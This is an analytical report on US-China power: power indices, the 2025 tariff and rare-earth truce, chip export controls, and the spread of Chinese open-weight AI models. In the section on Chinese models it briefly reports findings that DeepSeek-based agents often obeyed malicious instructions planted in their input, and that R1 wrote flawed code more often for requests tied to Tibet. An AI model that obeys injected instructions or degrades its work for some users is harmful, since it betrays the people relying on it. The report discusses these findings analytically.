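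Exchange rates distort this comparison too. China pays its soldiers in yuan at Chinese wages, and Lind cites an estimate that adjusting for this would add "well over $100 billion" to its military spending. Adding just $100 billion to SIPRI's figure would bring China to 46 percent of the American level. But a single year's budget leaves out the ships, aircraft and experience accumulated over decades, where the American lead is larger. The United States, however, has to spread its forces over several regions, while China can keep most of its forces close to home.

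All these totals may overstate the power of populous countries, which have to feed, police and care for their people before they can spend anything on foreign policy. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley therefore argues for measuring a country's net resources, which are what remains after subtracting such costs. He approximates this by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. In the nineteenth century, for example, China's economy was larger than Britain's, but most of its output went to keeping a poor population alive, and it lost two wars to Britain.

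The index is easy to work out for today. With 340 million people and a GDP of $30 trillion, the United States produces about $88,000 per head. China, with 1.4 billion people and $20 trillion, produces about $14,300. Because GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the index is the same as GDP squared divided by population:

$$\frac{\text{China}}{\text{United States}} = \left(\frac{20}{30}\right)^2 \times \frac{340}{1400} \approx 0.11$$

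China has about 11 percent of American power by this index, even though its economy is two thirds as large. With the World Bank's purchasing-power figures, the same formula gives 43 percent. The result quadruples because the index squares GDP, and China's GDP relative to America's doubles when measured at purchasing power instead of market rates. Lind, who used data for 2023 and the prices of 1990, got 36 percent. She points out that the median great power since 1820 had only 15 percent of the leader's score, so China's seemingly huge deficit is normal for a serious rival.

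At market rates, the index gives Germany, with a GDP of about $5 trillion and 84 million people, the same score as China, 11 percent. Hardly anyone believes that Germany could compete with the United States as China does. The formula goes wrong here because it treats additional people almost entirely as a burden and because a national average hides the most advanced parts of a country. Lind notes that about 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are far above the Chinese average. The Soviet Union never exceeded 37 percent of American GDP per head, but it built world-class space and nuclear technology by keeping its consumers poor.

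The older Composite Index of National Capability combines six indicators of population, economy and armed forces, including steel production, so countries score highly for sheer size. By its scores, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s and China was near parity with the United States in the 1980s, which few experts would accept. Researchers at the University of Denver's Korbel School have worked with indices that add nuclear weapons, technology and diplomatic ties. These additions make an index more complete, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

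Even when analysts agree on the data, the number of poles can depend on a cut-off. The Stimson Center describes a rule that counts how many of the strongest states it takes to hold half of all power resources. According to SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026), the United States accounts for 33 percent of world military spending, China for 12 percent and Russia for 6.6 percent. By military spending alone, the world is multipolar, because the top two states fall five points short of half and it takes Russia's share to pass it. The full rule also counts economic, industrial and demographic resources, but it would be just as sensitive to small differences near the 50 percent threshold.

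### Models, chips and computing

Assessments of AI also vary. Mohan lists AI among the fields that American firms dominate, while Lind describes the United States and China as the two global leaders. Both can be right if China is behind the United States but well ahead of every other country, which roughly matches the measurements.

The most direct measurement is how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale and measures how much earlier an American model reached the level of a new Chinese one. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. This estimate excludes unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. It may also understate how much Chinese developers depend on American work,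 since they can learn from American models already on the market. A seven-month lag is also a larger difference in ability when AI is improving quickly.

Computing power limits how many models a country can train and how many people can use them. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own, so the true ratio could be quite different. The shares are also based on where the computers are, not who uses them, so computing power that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, would not count toward China's share.

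China's chip industry lags in the most advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to keep out of China's reach. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of those controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia, its American competitor, was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Chinese companies' continued efforts to get Nvidia chips suggest that domestic supply was short. The United States is also vulnerable, because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

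The gap in investment looks even wider. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures mostly cover money that investors put into AI companies. They leave out large technology firms' spending on their own projects and government funds, which play a larger role in China. The gap in total spending could therefore be much smaller than the twelvefold gap in private investment.

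China comes closest to the United States in talent. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, up from 11 percent in China in 2019. America's lead thus depended partly on Chinese-educated researchers, some of whom could leave.

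| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at purchasing power, 2025 | 134 | Overstates what China can buy or lend abroad |
| GDP at market rates, 2025 | about 67 | Moves with the exchange rate |
| Leading AI researchers working in the country, 2022 | 67 | Counts authors at one conference |
| Beckley's index at purchasing power | 43 | Relies on a national average |
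| Military spending, 2025 | 35 | Ignores lower Chinese prices and accumulated equipment |
| Computing power in known AI clusters, 2025 | 20 | Covers a small part of the world's total |
| Beckley's index at market rates | 11 | Ranks Germany level with China |
| Income from intellectual property, 2021 | just under 10 | Misses technology that firms use themselves |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | 9 | Leaves out state funds and firms' own projects |

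China's score varies about fifteenfold across these measures, mostly because they capture different things. Better data would narrow the range for some measures, such as computing power, but would not settle whether royalties matter more than factories. The United States leads on all the AI measures, by margins that range from modest to overwhelming. Its lead appears much larger when measured by inputs such as chips and private investment than by the models themselves. Plausible explanations are that Chinese developers use their resources more efficiently or that they copy more.

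### Why resources are not the same as restraint

A country can have great resources and still fail to change what others do. The United States had the world's largest economy in 1939 but only its 19th-largest military, according to the Stimson Center, and Germany invaded Poland regardless. Five years later, the American military was the strongest in the world. In 1980, Japan scored 32 percent on Beckley's index, more than twice the median for a great power, but spent only 6 percent as much as the United States on its armed forces. Neither country was an effective military counterweight at the time because its government had not turned its wealth into forces that others had to fear.

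Governments may also choose not to use a resource they have. China and Russia can each veto any UN Security Council resolution, so both would receive the highest score on an index of power that counted veto rights. In November 2025, however, both criticized an American resolution on Gaza but let it pass because, in Mohan's account, they did not want to endanger a ceasefire.

Conversely, even a small resource can give a country leverage if others depend on it. Iran is far weaker than the United States by every measure in the table, yet during the 2026 war it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Gvalia and Lebanidze argue that Iran only had to prevent Washington from turning its military superiority into lasting political gains, not win the war. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which make up a tiny part of its GDP but which American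 manufacturers could not quickly replace.

Robert Keohane, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that when two sides depend on each other, the side that would lose less if the relationship changed has more power. Totals such as GDP cannot show which side that is, and the answer may differ by product. China had the advantage in rare earths, while the United States had it in advanced chips. Keohane adds that it is often unclear who has the advantage until a dispute strains the relationship.

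The same lag in AI could be trivial or decisive, depending on the use. A Chinese model seven months behind the frontier may be good enough to give a bank in Jakarta a real alternative to an American supplier. In a cyberattack, seven months could matter a lot if the newer model can find weaknesses that the older one cannot find or repair. China could therefore restrain American companies in the AI market while doing little to restrain the American government's use of AI.

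## Cases in which China did or did not restrain the United States

Since early 2025 the United States and China have clashed several times, and in some cases Washington gave way. Each clash can test the claim that China acts as a counterweight to American power, provided one asks what Washington wanted, what China or Russia did about it, and what else could explain the result. The tariff dispute of 2025 best supports the claim. The strikes on Iran, a United Nations resolution on Gaza and the seizure of Venezuela's president count against it. The American controls on AI chips, which Washington has both loosened and tightened, are harder to interpret.

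### The tariff dispute of 2025

President Trump began his second term wanting to shrink the trade deficit, bring factories home and stop Chinese firms from shipping the ingredients of fentanyl. He put an extra 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods on February 4, 2025, and raised it to 20 percent on March 4. China responded with tariffs on American fuel, machinery and food, and began requiring licenses to export five minor metals, including tungsten, but the United States did not change its policy.

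On April 2 Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, including another 34 percent on China. Two days later China matched that rate and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Both governments kept raising tariffs, and by April 12 the new American ones totaled 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent.

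Few goods are worth trading at such tariff rates. After talks in Geneva, the two sides announced on May 12 that the United States would lower its tariffs to 30 percent and China to 10 percent for 90 days. China also agreed to lift its other countermeasures, but its officials issued rare-earth export licenses so slowly that Ford ran short of magnets and closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May. The United States then stopped sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts to China. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5, and on June 10 their negotiators in London agreed that each country would ease its restrictions in return for the other doing the same. American software companies resumed sales to China in early July, and in August the two governments extended the tariff truce to November 10.

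A second confrontation began on September 29, when the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. On October 9 China announced its widest rare-earth controls yet. The new controls added five more elements and, for the first time, covered products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States has long used for semiconductors. The next day Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a one-year truce. The South China Morning Post reported that Trump called the meeting "My G2 meeting", a phrase that treats China as an equal of the United States.

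China suspended its October export controls for a year. It also promised to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients and end its retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, the United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025), and halted the planned 100 percent tariff, according to Fortune (2025). It also suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, which the law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes as "in return for" the delay of the Chinese controls. American officials usually defend export controls such as this one as a matter of national security that is not negotiable, so this exchange is the strongest evidence of restraint in the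 dispute.

China's gain was limited. The Affiliates Rule was only ten days old when Beijing retaliated, so suspending it mostly returned China to its position in September. Washington kept a 10 percent general tariff on Chinese goods and half of the fentanyl tariff. Mohan, who considers the world still unipolar, points out that China could not get Washington to lift many of the technology sanctions of the past decade.

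Mohan believes that the rare-earth restrictions forced Washington to negotiate, but other pressures also pushed it to do so. On April 9 Trump had paused most of the new tariffs on other countries after investors sold off American government bonds, although none of those countries had cut off a vital supply. The 145 percent tariff on Chinese goods also threatened American stores with shortages. The Geneva truce might therefore have happened without the rare-earth restrictions. The agreements in June and October are better evidence for Mohan's view, because tariffs were much lower by then and the two governments were openly trading access to minerals for looser export controls.

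Countries that had no such supply to withhold fared worse. In Mohan's account, the European Union accepted American tariffs with little protest and Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States. Canada retaliated with its own tariffs, but dropped most of them in September 2025 while Washington kept its duties on Canadian steel and cars. This suggests that China did better because of what it could withhold, and not simply because it fought back. The comparison is imperfect, since Canada depends far more than China on the American market.

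China has kept that advantage. The White House said Beijing would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls, yet the licensing system of April 2025 remains in force, according to Global Rift. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that shipments are still far below their level before the dispute escalated. On November 9, 2026, China extended the pause on its October controls by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned not to fulfill a promise all at once, and short extensions give Washington a reason to behave well until the next one.

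China's advantage in rare earths may not last, because the United States is working to replace Chinese supplies with its own. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed a minimum price for its rare earths. But refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and in the meantime American manufacturers still need Chinese export licenses.

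### Iran, Venezuela and Gaza

On June 22, 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft attacked three Iranian nuclear sites to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They used 30,000-pound bombs that no other country has. China and Russia condemned the attack and, with Pakistan, proposed a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire. Neither China nor Russia came to Iran's defense. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran that January, but the treaty did not commit either country to defend the other. Trump announced a ceasefire the day after the strikes, when the United States had already hit its chosen targets.

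China had lent Venezuela tens of billions of dollars and bought most of its oil, and Russia had sold it air defenses. American forces nevertheless seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, hours after he had received a Chinese envoy, and took him to New York to stand trial. China and Russia called the raid a violation of Venezuelan sovereignty, but Mohan judges that neither could respond meaningfully as the United States moved Venezuela away from both. The United States did limit itself by working with what remained of Maduro's government instead of occupying the country. Mohan connects such narrow aims with the American experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they are weak evidence that the United States feared a rival.

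China's goods substitution had given Venezuela another lender and another buyer for its oil, but not another protector. China may also have been unwilling to do more. It controlled rare-earth licenses at the time of both attacks, but did not publicly threaten to withhold them on behalf of Iran or Maduro. Doing so would have endangered agreements that Beijing had just reached for its own benefit. China was hardly balancing at all by Brooks and Wohlforth's test, which is based on what a government will give up to constrain the United States.

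The Gaza resolution shows China's unwillingness to restrain the United States more clearly, because China needed no ships or aircraft to stop it. The United States wanted the Security Council to approve Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas. Under the resolution, a "Board of Peace" chaired by Trump would oversee the ceasefire and reconstruction. Palestinian statehood would depend on reforms to the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. On November 17, 2025, thirteen members voted in favor, and China and Russia abstained, although either could have vetoed it. Both had reason to abstain because they were concerned for the ceasefire and valued the goodwill of Arab governments that had endorsed the plan.

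Those Arab governments had more influence on the text than China did. They pressed Washington to strengthen the wording on Palestinian self-determination, and Washington needed their help to carry out the plan. Trump has since tried to extend the board's mandate to conflicts around the world. Mohan warns that this could undercut the Security Council, in which case China's abstention will have helped to weaken its own veto.

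The longer war on Iran in 2026 also ended with the United States getting less than it had wanted, but mainly because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz. A memorandum of June 15 reopened the strait and started new nuclear talks without settling the underlying conflict. China contributed diplomacy, and its foreign minister made 26 phone calls in the weeks around the April ceasefire, by Gvalia and Lebanidze's count. They regard the war as a gift to China, which gained diplomatic standing from an American mistake but did not prevent it.

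### The controls on AI chips

In AI chips, by contrast, China depends on the United States, because Chinese developers need American designs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them "in fits and starts" since October 2022. The controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models.

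The Trump administration tightened these controls once in the spring of 2025 and then loosened them several times:

- In April it began to require a license for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. This stopped sales to China.
- In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January.
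- In July it agreed to license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue.
- In November it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the Busan truce.
- On December 8 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS decides on these sales case by case.

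Chinese leverage clearly explains the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and it probably contributed to the decision on the H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had made the H20 part of its deal over magnets. His statement is not conclusive, because an official who has just relaxed a security rule will want to present the change as a successful bargain. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group also counts "the easing of the technology embargo" among the things China has secured from Trump.

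American commercial interests explain other decisions better. The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and American allies, and much of that rule concerned sales to countries other than China. When Trump permitted H200 sales to China, he mentioned a payment to the US Treasury but no Chinese concession. Nvidia had also been lobbying hard. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said it had spent $5 million opposing his GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict chip sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had the White House's backing. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says that Huang raised profits at the expense of national security and that the government let him.

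Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, also sees a strategy behind the sales. If the administration wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American chips and models, selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American suppliers and preserves a way to control them later. Huang makes a similar case in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), though he has a financial interest in the sales. China's behavior fits this account. In the summer of 2025, its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, apparently because they saw dependence on Nvidia as a risk.

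In November 2026 the administration tightened its controls even though Beijing was still holding back rare earths and the truce was due to expire within weeks. This weakens the case that the loosening was mainly China's doing. The new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in foreign data centers on chips they could not import. A supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

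The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

That is enough for a company to run many AI services but far from enough to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centers. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

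American politics had changed more than Chinese power. Earlier that month Huang had resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. He soon returned, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned him twice while he was away. But the episode drew attention to smuggling, which Huang acknowledged before the Senate on December 3, and both parties pressed the administration to close loopholes.

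Congress may go further. Faisal reports that its leaders had agreed by December 3 to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of chips sold abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The bills could have little immediate effect on H200 sales, because Nvidia has already stopped selling the chip to China.

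A law would also weaken China's bargaining position. Trump could suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for minerals because it was a regulation, but he could not trade away a ban written into law unless the law allowed him to waive it. Beijing has promised to retaliate against new chip curbs. If the bills pass and China lets its pause on rare-earth export controls lapse on January 10, 2027, Washington's response will be a good test of how much leverage China's rare-earth supply gives it.

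### How far the pattern goes

The United States gave way when China could withhold something that American factories needed within weeks and could not buy elsewhere, but went ahead when the outcome depended on the ability to send forces to the Persian Gulf or the Caribbean. This is roughly what one would expect from how easily goods can be substituted and from the measurements of military reach. China used its leverage mainly for its own trade and technology, so third countries have little reason to count on its protection.

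The pattern may not hold close to China, where Chinese forces are strongest. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If the United States has held back over Taiwan to protect the truce, that restraint would matter more than a tariff cut. It would also be harder to detect, because officials can decide against an arms sale or a naval patrol without announcing it.

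Any list of well-known confrontations may understate China's influence, because successful deterrence leaves no crisis to study. It can also exaggerate that influence, because disputes that end in a summit attract more attention than the many decisions American officials made without considering China's reaction.

There are also too few cases to separate one cause from another. All of them took place under one president with an unusual taste for personal deals, and they affected one another. The Busan truce, for example, gave Beijing a reason to stay quiet about Venezuela two months later. None of the cases concerns an American decision about how fast to develop AI or how to use it. China's control over rare earths could in principle influence such decisions, but so far Beijing has used it to bargain over tariffs and export controls.

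## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American AI

China has not used its rare earths to influence how the United States develops AI, but Chinese companies may limit American influence by offering other countries a second supplier of AI models. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Even a customer who stays with OpenAI or Google could get better terms by threatening to switch to a Chinese model, but only if the customer could manage with that model.

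### What a downloaded model provides

A customer of a closed American model sends each request to the developer's computers, usually pays by the amount of text processed, and can lose access, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models briefly did in June 2026. A hospital can download an open-weight model and run it without patient records leaving the building, and engineers can train it further on a local language or a specialized subject. Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, built its first in-house model this way from the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in the state-linked Global Times.

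The weights are free, but running them can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and one of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141:

$$\frac{2{,}800}{141} \approx 20 \text{ chips}$$

Compressing the parameters can halve that number, but a public service with many users needs far more chips, as well as a data center, electricity and engineers to keep the system secure. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good gaming computer. A downloaded model improves only if its owner retrains it or the developer releases a new version.

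### From DeepSeek to Kimi

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model came close to the best American ones, and the company said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost only $5.58 million, excluding earlier research. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025).

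R1 also mattered politically because American export controls were supposed to prevent Chinese companies from getting this close. But it was weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States had allowed China to buy until late 2023.

By January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of tests. It cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. These figures are from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies publish their weights out of strategy or necessity. These companies have fewer chips than their American rivals, and Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

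Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more official debut, presenting it on July 17, 2026, at the opening of a Shanghai AI conference. Xi Jinping, speaking at the conference for the first time, promised to provide AI as an "international public good" and promoted a new China-led AI organization. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that the launch contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares. Moonshot released the weights ten days after the launch. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's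 AI push to the Global South* (2026). By late November Moonshot had released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Estimates of China's share range from 6 to 73 percent, depending on what researchers count. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses Similarweb's web-traffic estimates for visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 leading open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It also uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Stanford researchers counted downloads of all kinds of models on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development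 during 2025*.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share (%) | American share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to major chatbot websites | August 2025 | about 6 | about 93 |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17 | 16 |
| Downloads of leading open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 | 35 |
| Tokens processed by the top ten open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73 | at most 27 |

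The last two rows leave out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, so they show a Chinese lead only in open models. This is compatible with an overwhelming American lead among ordinary chatbot users. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of its downloads over the past year at 41 percent, which is higher than Stanford's figure. About half of the site's downloads are of models with no clear home country, and the two figures may differ largely because only one includes those models in the total.

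Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model a hundred times adds a hundred downloads, while a bank that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are useful but no substitute for the most capable American systems. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's much larger figure of more than 10 billion downloads, but doesn't explain how the ministry calculated it.

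Token counts measure use more directly, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's total. According to People's Daily, Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of November 9, 2026, or about 17 trillion a day, and had led the platform's rankings for 29 weeks. People and companies in China were using more than 500 trillion tokens a day at the time.

Website visits provide the best data for comparing countries. After DeepSeek released R1, China's worldwide share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, then fell by more than half as interest in DeepSeek faded. In the first eight months of 2025, it was above 10 percent in 30 countries and above 20 percent in 11. It reached 35 percent in Yemen, up from 5 percent the year before, but was only 4 percent in the United States. Poorer countries tended to have higher shares, though the correlation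 with income per head was weak, at −0.25. Wang and Siler-Evans found that prices, language support and diplomacy did not explain the pattern well either. They think the true Chinese share is probably higher, because many Chinese models are downloadable and their data exclude models running on users' own machines, as well as phone apps and companies' software connected to a model.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft measures AI use with anonymized data from its own software, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, but the adjustment is probably less accurate where few people use Microsoft products. High shares do not always reflect a free choice,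 because American services face restrictions in Russia, Cuba and Belarus, and many people there could not easily have picked ChatGPT. Elsewhere, DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

### The Chinese case for open models

In September 2025, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who is in frequent contact with Chinese officials, argued in *China's AI Strategy* that open models could help China win. He says American companies are betting on a sudden leap to godlike AI, while most Chinese companies make money from practical uses in mines, ports and hospitals. Chinese companies also give their models away, which he says is "continuously thwarting the monopolistic ambitions" of their American rivals. Free models bring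 foreign developers over to China's side, much as Mao's forces built up strength in the countryside before taking the cities.

Di thinks victory will ultimately depend on who gets data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States. He therefore wants Beijing to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to spread Chinese AI of every kind, from driverless cars to military systems, even at a loss. He hopes for a "price revolution" in AI like the one Chinese factories brought to manufactured goods.

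This plan has a gap because the free weights that do the most to make other countries independent also do the least to help China win. A Kenyan company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends no data or money to China. China gains what Di wants only if the company also buys Chinese cloud services or devices, and those could give Beijing the kind of leverage that Washington has now.

Qi Dapeng, a professor at the Chinese military's National Defense University, had made a more idealistic case that March in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argued DeepSeek had shown that better algorithms could make up for weaker chips, so American companies could no longer keep others out by spending more. He wrote that most countries had welcomed DeepSeek and that its success was encouraging Europe and the Global South to develop their own AI. He also saw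 a growing consensus that AI should be open to all, citing a declaration that 61 countries signed in Paris in February 2025. He argued that if Washington tried to contain China anyway, it would isolate itself, and AI would become multipolar.

Some of Qi's evidence is weak. He asked Grok 3, an American chatbot, to forecast the future of AI, and it predicted a world dominated by the United States and China. It predicted a multipolar world only after he asked it to suppose that China would put cooperation with most countries ahead of confronting the United States. He also credits DeepSeek's model with breaking an American monopoly, but by his own account it depended on chips from Nvidia, an American company that controlled 90 percent of the world's supply of high-end ones.

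### Whether one dependence replaces another

Enrique Dans, writing for CEPA, a think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation, accepts that Chinese models could lower prices and weaken the hold of American companies. But he warns that a country can download a model for free and still come to rely on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security systems. He is almost as critical of the United States, whose government uses sanctions and export controls to protect its lead. He thinks the best outcome is for Chinese competition to create openings for everyone else.

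Users depend less on China when they run a Chinese model on their own servers than when they use the developer's app. DeepSeek's app sends what people type to servers in China, which is one reason Italy blocked it and Australia, South Korea and the United States restricted its use in government. A German company that runs the same model on its own server does not have to send any data to China.

Censorship is harder to avoid, because developers train it into the model. Chinese models have to follow the government's line on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen Square massacre. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. It also found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those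 running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it has an interest in the result. But the security company CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, 27 percent of the time instead of the usual 19 percent.

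Users with enough skill can remove some of this. Within a month of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about Tiananmen and published the result. A small country's ministry may not have engineers who can do the same, and it would first have to notice a problem as subtle as the one CrowdStrike found.

The need for American chips is probably a bigger obstacle to independence from Washington. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* lists limited access to advanced chips as a weakness of China's AI industry, which suggests that China has few to spare for foreign customers. So a country that wants to run Kimi K3 on a large scale will usually need Nvidia chips, which the American government can restrict, as it did again in November 2026.

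Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models. Meta was once the leading American developer of open models, but Luong cites reports from late 2025 that it might keep its next flagship closed. If Moonshot did the same, its users could keep using the versions they had, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

### The American response

Washington's main response is to sell more American AI. Under an order that President Trump signed in July 2025, groups of companies can offer foreign buyers chips, data centers, models and security as a single package. A year later the program had received 78 applications, three times as many as expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, called it "a race America has to win." *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*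 (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department selected 33 groups, whose exports will get priority reviews. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Applications for particular foreign deals were due to open only on November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). It is therefore too early to tell whether the program will win over countries that would otherwise have bought from China.

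In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the government may simply approve sales that companies would have pursued anyway. The same doubt applies to the deal for tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar, a rich American partner, would probably have wanted Nvidia's chips without any encouragement.

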